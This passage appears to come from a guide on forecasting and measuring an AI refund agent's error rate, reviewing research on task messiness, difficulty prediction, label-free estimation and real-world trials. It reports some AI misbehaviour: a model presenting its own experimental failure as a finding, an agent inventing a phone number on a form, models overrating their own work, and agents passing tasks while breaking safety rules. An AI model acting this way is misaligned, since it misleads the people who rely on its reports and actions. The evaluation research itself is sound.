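The success rate of attacks on an inbox may well follow the same course, staying low until someone finds a trick and then high until the retailer stops it. A single monthly average would describe neither period, so the retailer should forecast an ordinary month and a bad one separately, with perhaps 0.1 large payouts in the first and 20 in the second. Those 20 would cost about $100,000, or at most $10,000 with the $500 cap. If staff check every large payout the same day and can switch the agent off, they may stop the trick after the first few payouts.

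## Forecasting success from descriptions of the tasks

So far, the retailer has had to forecast the refund agent's errors by running it, either on emails that staff had already answered or against people hired to attack it. Predicting from an email's text whether the agent will handle it correctly would be much cheaper, and would let the retailer compare several inboxes in a day, before building anything. Researchers have tried such predictions mostly for programming tasks, which have the most public results.

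### Messiness

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues used these times in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to calculate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

Agents seemed to do worse on some tasks than their length would suggest, particularly when the work was messy. The team therefore checked each of the longer tasks for 16 properties and gave it one point for each that applied. These are the most relevant to an open environment:

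- an early mistake could permanently limit how well the agent does;
- the agent has to ration something it cannot replace, such as a fixed number of guesses;
- the surroundings change even if the agent does nothing;
- an opponent exploits the agent's mistakes;
- the agent has to coordinate with others in real time;
- it has to find information it could not have known beforehand;
- it cannot easily check its answer while working;
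- something unusual about the situation causes much of the difficulty.

Among tasks of similar length, each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. The score explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

However, the tasks were not very messy. They averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so applying the 8-point figure to work like that means extrapolating beyond the data.

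The invented retailer's inbox has at least three of these properties that the form lacks. Customers may write again before the agent has finished, some senders will exploit its mistakes, and the agent has to look up order numbers that people forget to include. Losing 8 percentage points for each of the three would reduce the agent's success rate from 99% to about 75%, or 2,500 errors a month. That estimate is probably far too pessimistic, for a reason given below.

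### A five-minute task that defeated every run

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on real work from METR's code repository. One task was to add simple comments to ten files. The code's maintainers needed less than five minutes, so the task should have been easy for agents, but the agents failed in all 30 runs.

An outside contractor took 93 minutes on the same task and earned only partial credit. On the tasks they attempted, contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their times predicted the agents' success much better than the maintainers' times did. The maintainers were fast because they already knew the code, which neither the contractors nor the agents did. Compared with the contractors, the agents usually knew the tools better but struggled more with the wider context.

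The retailer could easily make this mistake. An experienced employee might handle an email in thirty seconds because they remember that a supplier sent out a bad batch in March. To measure difficulty by time, the retailer should time a new recruit who has only the documents the agent will have.

Sometimes a messier task is easier for an agent. In one test, people and agents had to find a fact in a folder of documents. Researchers then replaced the file names with meaningless ones and stopped naming the report that contained the answer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", but the name used in the document was "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact name, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions didn't name the report, it searched more widely.

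### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a method from educational testing that puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. Applied to AI, it gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose the refund agent gets 99% of form requests right, so its ability is 4.6 units above their difficulty. If emails are 2 units harder, its ability is only 2.6 units above their difficulty, and it gets 93% of them right. A second agent, one unit less able, would get 97% of form requests right but only 83% of emails, so a small gap between two agents on easy cases can be large on harder ones.

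The formula also shows why percentage points measured on hard tasks can't be subtracted from a score on easy ones, as they were in the estimate of 2,500 errors. Near a 50% success rate, a fall of 8 percentage points corresponds to a shift of about a third of a unit. Three points of messiness therefore shift the refund agent by about one unit, which reduces its success rate from 99% to 97.4% and produces 260 errors a month, about a tenth of the earlier figure. Neither estimate is very reliable, because METR measured the effect on software tasks rather than refunds.

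METR's time horizon uses nearly the same curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The horizon therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. At 80% success, it is roughly a fifth as long as at 50%. If the curve held up to 99%, the horizon would be about 1/200 as long as at 50%, or half a minute for o3. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure the horizon even at 95%. So success on half of two-hour tasks is weak evidence that a model can answer short emails with one error in a hundred.

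A model with one ability score per agent wrongly implies that the better agent is better on every task. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are a counterexample, since their ranking reversed on the altered computer tasks described earlier. The method can still be useful if such reversals are uncommon.

### Predicting difficulty before any run

Researchers normally estimate a task's difficulty from the results of agents that have attempted it. A new task has no results, so they have to predict its difficulty from its description.

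In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tested how well a task's difficulty can be predicted from features available without running an agent. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas such as programming, web browsing, mathematics and office work, and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 497 agents.

Some features measure a language model's uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task and writes reasoning about it. A smaller model then assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in that reasoning. The entropy of these probabilities is high where many continuations seem plausible. Other features include the length and structure of the description, how much five small models disagree, and *embeddings*, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

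The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty within each benchmark, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. A benchmark is familiar if the predictor was trained on other tasks from it.

| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
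| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

In a supplementary analysis with slightly different settings, the full predictor correctly picked the harder of two tasks about 68% of the time on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictor's accuracy varied greatly across the unseen benchmarks, so it may have been little better than guessing on some of them.

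An inbox where no agent has worked is like an unseen benchmark, so the retailer should expect a figure closer to 60% than 68%. That is enough to help it choose which emails to test first, but not to decide which ones the agent can handle safely.

Such a predictor's errors can also point to information missing from a task's description. Agents solved one programming task only 9% of the time, although the predictor had rated it as about average in difficulty. OpenAI had already found that the task's description left out necessary information. If the refund agent keeps failing on emails that look easy, the retailer should check whether its policy document also leaves out something the agent needs.

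### Why a constant guess can score well

Researchers often score these predictors by AUC, another name for the AUROC that Miller and colleagues used for image classifiers. AUC is the chance that a random successful attempt gets a higher predicted chance of success than a random failed one. Krsteski and Meyer show that AUC can be misleading. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715. Stronger agents succeed more often, so a predictor can score well using only the identity of the agent.

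Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark, so an AUC of 0.8 on this data would not be impressive. Difficulties estimated from actual results reached 0.937.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports its predictions for coding agents as AUC, so they should be compared with a simple baseline. The best predictors mostly used ratings from a language model that had read the task, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. The baseline used only an average success rate for the agent or its underlying model. The last column uses task difficulties estimated from actual results.

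| Benchmark | Baseline | Best predictor | Difficulties from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro, new tasks | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, new tasks | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| GSO, new tasks | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| SWE-bench Pro, whole benchmark unseen | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO, whole benchmark unseen | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

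The predictors closed between 31% and 54% of the distance from the baseline to the last column. So the descriptions contain information about difficulty, but most of the AUC comes from other sources. Part of the advantage also depends on having a correct solution to read, which the retailer would have for emails that staff had already answered but not for new ones.

Ge and colleagues had more success predicting how new combinations of familiar parts would perform. They estimated an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its language model and another for its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. For unseen combinations, this gave AUCs of 0.930 and 0.923 on two benchmarks, close to the maximum of 1. Before any testing, the predicted ability of a new combination was about as accurate as an estimate from testing it on 10 randomly chosen tasks. After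 about 40 tasks, starting with the prediction no longer improved the estimate. A retailer that can test 40 emails therefore gains little from this kind of forecast.

A high AUC can also hide the fact that a predictor cannot tell which attempt at a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that tried two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor simply gives every attempt its task's failure rate. There are 10 successes and 10 failures, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easier task and the failure from the harder one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 18 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore

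(81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90

But within either task, the predictor's AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing.

Monitors that watched the early part of an agent's run did little better, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. They would have needed AUCs of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping bad runs early to produce a net saving. Predictions of task difficulty were more useful for allocating computing power, and the same may be true of staff time. If the thousand emails rated hardest contained a quarter of the refund agent's errors, sending them to staff would prevent those errors for a tenth of the work. The retailer can measure that share using emails whose outcomes it already knows.

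### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each task on 18 scales rather than giving it a single difficulty score, which would not explain why the task is hard. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences, understanding other minds and identifying relevant information. Ratings run from 0, which means that the task does not require the ability, to "5 or above". A language model assigns them using written rubrics.

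The team then runs a model on 16,108 questions rated this way. The model's level on a scale is the demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's level is only 2.

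Two of the scales are especially relevant to the inbox. *Atypicality* measures how unusual a task is, which matters because a model may succeed on a common task only by having seen something similar in training. *Volume* measures how much work a task contains, even if each part is easy. An email about three orders has a higher volume than an email about one. If the agent had an independent 1% chance of getting each order wrong, it would make at least one error on about 3% of three-order emails.

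For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict its success from the ratings and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed. The table compares these predictors with a language model they trained to predict success directly from the question. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. All columns except o1's are averages weighted toward the more accurate models.

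| Questions | AUROC from ratings | AUROC for o1 | AUROC from text | Calibration error from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 4 points |

Each predictor covers a single language model, so differences in strength between models can't explain these scores. Some of the AUROC may still come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones, an effect that Krsteski and Meyer took care to exclude. The ratings predicted success no better than the text did on familiar tasks, but they generalized better to unseen benchmarks.

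Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of research since published in *Nature*, reports that the method predicts success with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the research, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the same strategy would be 99% accurate but detect none of the errors.

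The calibration error matters more for the retailer's forecast. An average error of four percentage points is quite good for a model that gets 70% right, but it is four times the error rate the retailer is trying to predict for an agent that errs 1% of the time.

The questions also included few tasks for agents and few that were very hard. Zhou and colleagues think the shortage of hard questions is one reason predictions for the strongest models got worse on unseen benchmarks. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the original questions would probably be even less useful for predicting where they fail. The retailer could still use the rubrics to compare form requests with emails. If emails are more demanding on only two or three scales, those would be the best places to look for failures.

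### The dispute over open-ended work

Nearly all of these predictors were trained on tasks whose answers a program could check. Whether they apply to an open environment depends partly on whether agents do equally well on tasks where success can't be defined as precisely.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Ten days later, METR published results in which public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

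Some of METR's results also support the sceptics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and called for much more work on the question.

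The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because models can improve on open-ended tasks and still fall further behind their own performance on checkable ones. Current training methods are a good reason to expect this widening gap, since developers reward models for correct answers, which is easiest when software can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

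The older data on messiness suggest the opposite. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the less messy half, so the gap between them did not grow. This is only weak evidence about open-ended work, since even the messier half scored no more than 8 out of 16 for messiness.

Agents currently seem clearly worse at open-ended work, but it is unclear whether the gap is widening. To find out, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks and have people score the results without knowing which model produced them. Open-world evaluations, which give agents long, messy tasks in real settings, could supply some of this evidence.

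The dispute affects only part of the retailer's inbox. The policy determines a right answer for most refund requests, but not for those that ask for a goodwill gesture or come from a loyal customer who has just missed the deadline. The retailer can separate the two kinds by having two employees decide the same emails independently. Results from checkable tasks are a reasonable starting point for emails on which the employees usually agree. If they often disagree, a forecast based on such tasks is likely to be too optimistic, and the retailer first has to decide what would count as an error.

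### Why a fitted threshold ages

Suppose the retailer finds that the refund agent does well on emails with up to five points of messiness, and sends all the others to staff. That limit describes one agent at one time. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

An agent that last year's rule limited to one-hour tasks might now handle ten-hour tasks equally well. If ability only rises like this, the old limit is too cautious, and staff answer emails the agent could have handled.

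A more serious problem arises if different things are difficult for newer models. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. In 31 failed runs, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 and abandoned the task too early in 8. In 32 failed runs by the later o1, the counts were 2 and 16. Some of this change may be because o1 failed on harder tasks. Still, when applied to o1, a predictor trained on GPT-4's failures would have given too much weight to situations where an agent is likely to repeat itself.

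The choice of features can become outdated in the same way. METR's staff picked the 16 properties partly because they expected the models of the time to struggle with them. They warn that adjustments based on messiness will probably work less well for much older or newer models. Difficulty estimates from a pool of agents also depend on how old the agents are. The agents in Krsteski and Meyer's data date from 2023 to 2026, so a task can be rated as difficult mainly because the older ones failed it.

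The general scales should stay useful longer because they rate a task's demands separately from a model's ability. When a new model comes out, the task ratings can stay the same, and only the model's levels have to be measured. But the scales will need more levels at the top as models improve, and the ratings will miss any weakness that nobody thought to rate.

The retailer can keep a few hundred emails of varied difficulty, along with the decisions staff made on them, and run the agent on them again whenever its model, instructions or tools change. If the new agent succeeds on emails above the old limit, the retailer can consider raising it. If the agent starts to fail on emails rated easy, moving the limit will not help, and the retailer has to find out what those emails have in common.

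## Sampling and trialling in the real environment

A forecast based on the text of an email is a guess until someone checks it against the inbox. The invented retailer can check it in several ways, and it makes sense to start with those that cost least and put nobody's money at risk.

| Method | Who judges the agent's decisions | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on stored emails without checking its decisions | Nobody | Nothing |
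| Run it on stored emails that staff have already answered | Staff, in advance | Nothing |
| Run it on live emails without using its decisions | Staff, as they answer | Nothing, if its tools can't change anything |
| Turn real emails into a reusable test | Staff, once | Nothing |
| Let it answer customers under supervision | Staff, before or after each decision takes effect | Some money and goodwill |

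### Estimating accuracy without labels

An email is *labelled* if someone has recorded the right decision for it. Labelling takes staff time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels. They usually have labelled cases from the old environment and unlabelled ones from the new. The retailer is in the same position if it has form results and unread emails.

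One group of methods uses the model's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it picks. If confidence were accurate, a model with an average confidence of 95% would be right 95% of the time. Models are often overconfident, so a method called *average thresholded confidence* uses the old results to correct for this. The refund agent was right on 99% of form requests, so the retailer would find the confidence level that 99% of form requests exceed. If only 94% of emails exceed it, the estimated accuracy on emails is 94%, which would mean 600 errors a month.

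A language-model agent doesn't output one reliable probability for a decision. The retailer could run it twenty times on each email and count how often it makes the same decision, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time would seem completely confident. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the games it lost to its adversary.

The other main group of methods uses agreement between models. It grew out of a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Researchers compared many classifiers and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too, with the results close to a straight line. Later work found that, where this was true, the rate at which pairs of models agreed followed nearly the same line. Nobody needs labels to count agreements, so a researcher could find the line from agreement and then read off the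 accuracy. A simplified version is

estimated accuracy on emails = accuracy on form × (agreement on emails / agreement on form)

If two agents agreed on 98% of form requests and 92% of emails, the estimate would be

99% × 92% / 98% = 92.9%

or about 710 errors a month.

### When these estimates fail

Agreement methods rely on a pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, but this pattern can reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training data, combined with features irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to break it. The models with the best results on familiar data can then have the worst results on shifted data. They proved a bound on the error for a simple linear classifier and demonstrated the effect on real datasets.

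Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far, *ODP-Bench*, which applied ten estimation methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods ranked models well on synthetic corruptions, such as noise added to a picture, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as pictures from a different camera location or of different groups of people. Earlier studies had mostly used synthetic corruptions, which made the methods look better than they were.

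One of the datasets shows how a natural shift can make a confidence method fail. A model learns to recognise hair colour from photographs of mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and is then tested mostly on blond men. If it has learned to associate men's faces with dark hair, it will be wrong about many of them, and there is no reason to expect its confidence to fall. Blurring a picture, by contrast, removes information that the model relies on, so its confidence tends to fall along with its accuracy.

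Agreement between language models has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In one collection of 349 models, every pair matched more often than the 12.7% expected from random wrong answers. Matches were more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If three leading models all accept the same forged receipt, their agreement is evidence only that they make the same mistake. The ratio in the formula above partly allows for this, because shared errors also raise agreement on the form. It still fails if emails cause shared errors more often than form requests did, which is likely if some senders are trying to mislead the models.

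Medical imaging provides a more recent example. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared ways to pick the best of several models for recognising white blood cells when images come from different equipment. With equal numbers of each cell type, accuracy on the original images was a poor guide to performance on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.88 for agreement between models and 0.89 for how evenly a model spread its predictions over the cell types.

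But real blood doesn't contain equal numbers of each type. When the researchers made some types much more common, the third measure failed consistently. This is unsurprising, because a model that spreads its predictions evenly over an uneven sample must be getting many of them wrong. They did not test agreement under those conditions, and concluded that none of the label-free methods had been shown to work when the proportions change. The mix of returns and damage claims changed in this way when the retailer moved from the form to email.

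Some results are more encouraging. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studied models of linked data, such as networks of products. In an artificial test, a label-free estimate tracked the model's falling accuracy much more closely than assuming no change did. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with a method that measures how far a detector's predictions are from the mixture of labels in its training data. The second method was less sensitive to shifts, and most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the true error rate.

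That may be good enough to tell whether a radar detector has stopped working. But the refund agent's error rate is probably between 1% and 6%, so an estimate that could be off by 0.1, or ten percentage points, would be of little use.

### Why every label-free method needs an assumption

Better methods can't completely solve this problem, because the agent's error rate can differ between two inboxes whose emails look identical. Suppose one email in ten contains a photograph of a broken lamp, and the agent pays a refund on every one. If all the photographs are genuine, the agent's overall error rate is 2%. If customers copied half of them from the internet, the agent is wrong on another 5% of emails and its error rate is 7%.

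The agent makes the same decisions in both inboxes, with the same confidence, and agrees equally often with other agents. Any method that uses only the emails and the agents' outputs must therefore give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 4.5% is off by 2.5 percentage points for each inbox, and any other estimate is off by more for one of them.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a formal version of this case, in which the inputs keep the same distribution but the correct labels change at random. A tester cannot detect the change from any amount of unlabelled data, but with labels it is one of the easiest cases, because the tester only has to estimate a single error rate.

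An estimate without labels therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed. There are two common ones:

- *Covariate shift* means that the mixture of inputs has changed, but the right answer for any given input is the same as before.
- *Label shift* means that the right answers occur in different proportions, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that give a list of possible answers instead of one. It concludes that a label-free method may be justified if someone has verified that the shift is of a suitable kind. Without that verification, testers can use unlabelled data to describe how the inputs changed, but they need labelled cases from the new environment to certify how reliable the classifier is on each class.

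For the refund agent, it is reasonable to assume covariate shift for emails that a logged-in customer could have sent through the form. The assumption fails for emails from impostors, whom the login page used to keep out, because the agent should refuse them even when the same words from a real customer would justify a refund.

The retailer can still use these estimates as an alarm, although it learns very little if agreement between agents stays at 98%. If agreement falls to 92%, something has probably gone wrong, and the emails on which the agents disagree are a good place to look.

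### Checking a sample with labels

The best-known warning about skipping a local check comes from medicine. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had it.

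Different definitions of sepsis and different choices about which scores to count may explain part of the gap. A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests that timing was a large part of the problem. When it counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection, the model did no better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on what doctors did once they were already worried, when a warning was of little use.

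A hospital could have discovered this from its own records before any alert reached a nurse. The retailer can also test its agent on past records, because staff have already answered the 1,000 emails in its sample. If the agent's decision is wrong on 30 of them, its estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%, or 210 to 430 errors a month. That range includes the earlier forecast of 341 errors but excludes the 100 forecast from the form results alone.

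The full sample also tests the agent more fairly on the whole inbox than the 40 one-off emails alone, because it contains familiar requests in their real proportions. The retailer has to hide the employee's reply from the agent, along with anything staff added to the order record while dealing with the email. Otherwise the agent could get credit for a decision that someone else had already made, as the sepsis model apparently did.

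The retailer can make its labels go further by using agreement to decide where to spend them. Suppose two agents disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 new emails. Staff label 200 random emails from those 1,000 and another 200 from the remaining 9,000. If the refund agent is wrong on 40 of the first 200 and 2 of the second, the estimated error rate is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

The estimate from these 400 labels is about as precise as one from 585 labels on randomly chosen emails. It remains valid even if the two agents make the same mistakes, because staff also check emails on which the agents agree. However, the method saves less work when the agents share mistakes.

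### Silent running

In *silent running*, the agent receives every email as it arrives and records what it would do, while staff still write the replies. Its tools for reading orders work normally, but when it tries to pay a refund, the system only logs the attempt.

A silent run catches problems that may not appear in a stored sample. The order database may be slow on Monday mornings, or an attachment may arrive in a format that the archive had converted. A faulty batch of lamps would produce its 800 referrals in one day, so the retailer would learn that it has too few staff to handle them. A silent run also continues into new weeks and seasons, whereas the original 1,000 emails covered about three days.

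Staff decisions provide the labels, but staff make mistakes too. Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 450 of the month's 10,000 emails. A second employee reviews these without knowing which decision came from the agent, and finds that the agent was wrong on 280 and the staff on 170. The reviewer then checks 500 random emails from the 9,550 on which they agreed, and finds that both were wrong on 2 of them. That suggests about 38 shared errors in the month, so

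errors per month ≈ 280 + 38 = 318

The retailer would have counted 450 mistakes by the agent if it had treated every disagreement as one, and 280 if it had ignored the emails without a disagreement.

Silent running also lets the retailer show that large wrongful payouts are rare before the agent answers any customers. With the $500 cap, the retailer needed 30,000 clean messages under the rule of three, and a three-month silent run would provide them at no risk.

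However, those messages would cover only the agent's first decision on each email. If the agent would have asked a customer for a receipt, the question is never sent, so nobody learns how it would have handled the reply. Attackers also can't see how the agent responds. Someone who writes five times after being refused by a person may behave differently with software, and people don't yet know that an agent is issuing refunds. Three months without problems would therefore be good evidence that the agent can handle ordinary customers, but only weak evidence that it can handle people trying to trick it.

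### Tests built from real use

A silent run tests one agent, so the retailer would have to repeat it for every new model. The retailer can instead turn a selection of real emails into a reusable test. Two such tests from November 2026 show how well this can work and how much the results depend on the marking.

The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops open-source software for running agents, created the ShellBench benchmark with several partners. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a set of 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. A typical task has a request of about 43 words and a workspace of 188 files, including emails, receipts and spreadsheets. Most tasks also contain a complication, such as an outdated record, two similar accounts or a malicious instruction.

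*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports 53,100 runs with 12 models and five *harnesses*, or scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. Average scores differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%. OpenClaw's own harness scored highest, but its lead is too small to suggest much bias.

Repeated attempts are more informative than the average. GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and 48.8% all three times. If every attempt had had the same independent 62.5% chance of success, these figures would have been

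1 − 0.375^3 = 95% and 0.625^3 = 24%

So the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The model passed about half of the tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. Koc notes that the automated judge, which marked each run only once, may have caused some of the inconsistency.

The refund agent's two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the agent always gets gift-card refunds wrong, the retailer can send those to staff. If it gets the same request wrong one time in three, sorting requests by type won't separate the good decisions from the bad. The retailer could instead run the agent three times on each such email and involve staff when the decisions differ.

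A pass rate also depends heavily on what counts as passing. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. It picked the right one in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), but only 152 attempts (29%) met every requirement. Another 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Someone who just wants to know where to eat would count all 522 as passes.

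Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that 51% of failures involved missing information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. A retailer that has to justify refusals to a regulator should probably use the strict standard, but for a simple approval it would greatly understate how useful the agent is.

An agent can also behave unsafely while giving correct answers. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that otherwise met the correctness requirements, or about one in ten. Some of these failures involved recommending payments. If the retailer checked only whether each customer got the right answer, it would miss an agent that sent another customer's address to a stranger before answering correctly.

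The retailer should copy ShellBench's method but not treat its pass rates as forecasts, because the retailer's emails cover a much narrower range than the benchmark's tasks. When it selects emails for the test, it will be tempted to drop those on which staff can't agree, because they are awkward to mark. Dropping them would make the test easier than the real inbox, so the retailer should record how many it drops and report them separately.

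### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People marked the results against the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

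Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. An average of 65% was compatible with one job that a model could nearly take over and several that it couldn't.

The November round is the clearest evidence that a general benchmark can miss a large difference between models in a particular environment. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Neither model met the employee standard on any task. A month earlier, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on Epoch's work.

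Two rounds with a small number of tasks can't establish how often this happens, and a few unusual tasks could account for much of a 17-point gap. The index may also be a good guide to average performance across many workplaces, but the retailer has only one inbox. If two models have similar scores on a public index, the retailer should test both on its own labelled emails before choosing, which would take an afternoon.

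Hong also found that models rated their own output above better work by people. A retailer that uses a language model to mark the refund agent should therefore have staff mark a random sample of the results as well, particularly if the marker and the agent are built on the same model.

### What a supervised trial can add

All of these methods leave out the effect of the agent's actions on the world, which people can observe only by letting it act. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for trials in which an agent attempts one long, messy task in a real setting while people watch, help where necessary and read its logs afterwards.

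They argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate ability. Benchmarks can overstate it because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because test designers leave out much of the mess of real work. Benchmarks can understate it because an agent may fail for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website's check that the user is human or too small a budget for each task. A person can clear such an obstacle in a single trial, but not in hundreds of automated runs.

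For the first trial in their CRUX project, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

The trial cost about $991. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check without being prompted, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Preparing the trial took another eight hours of work and $50, and two dry runs revealed faults in the set-up that would have spoiled the result.

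People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had given it. The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number on Apple's form instead of asking for one. Nobody noticed this error at the time, and Apple approved the app. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

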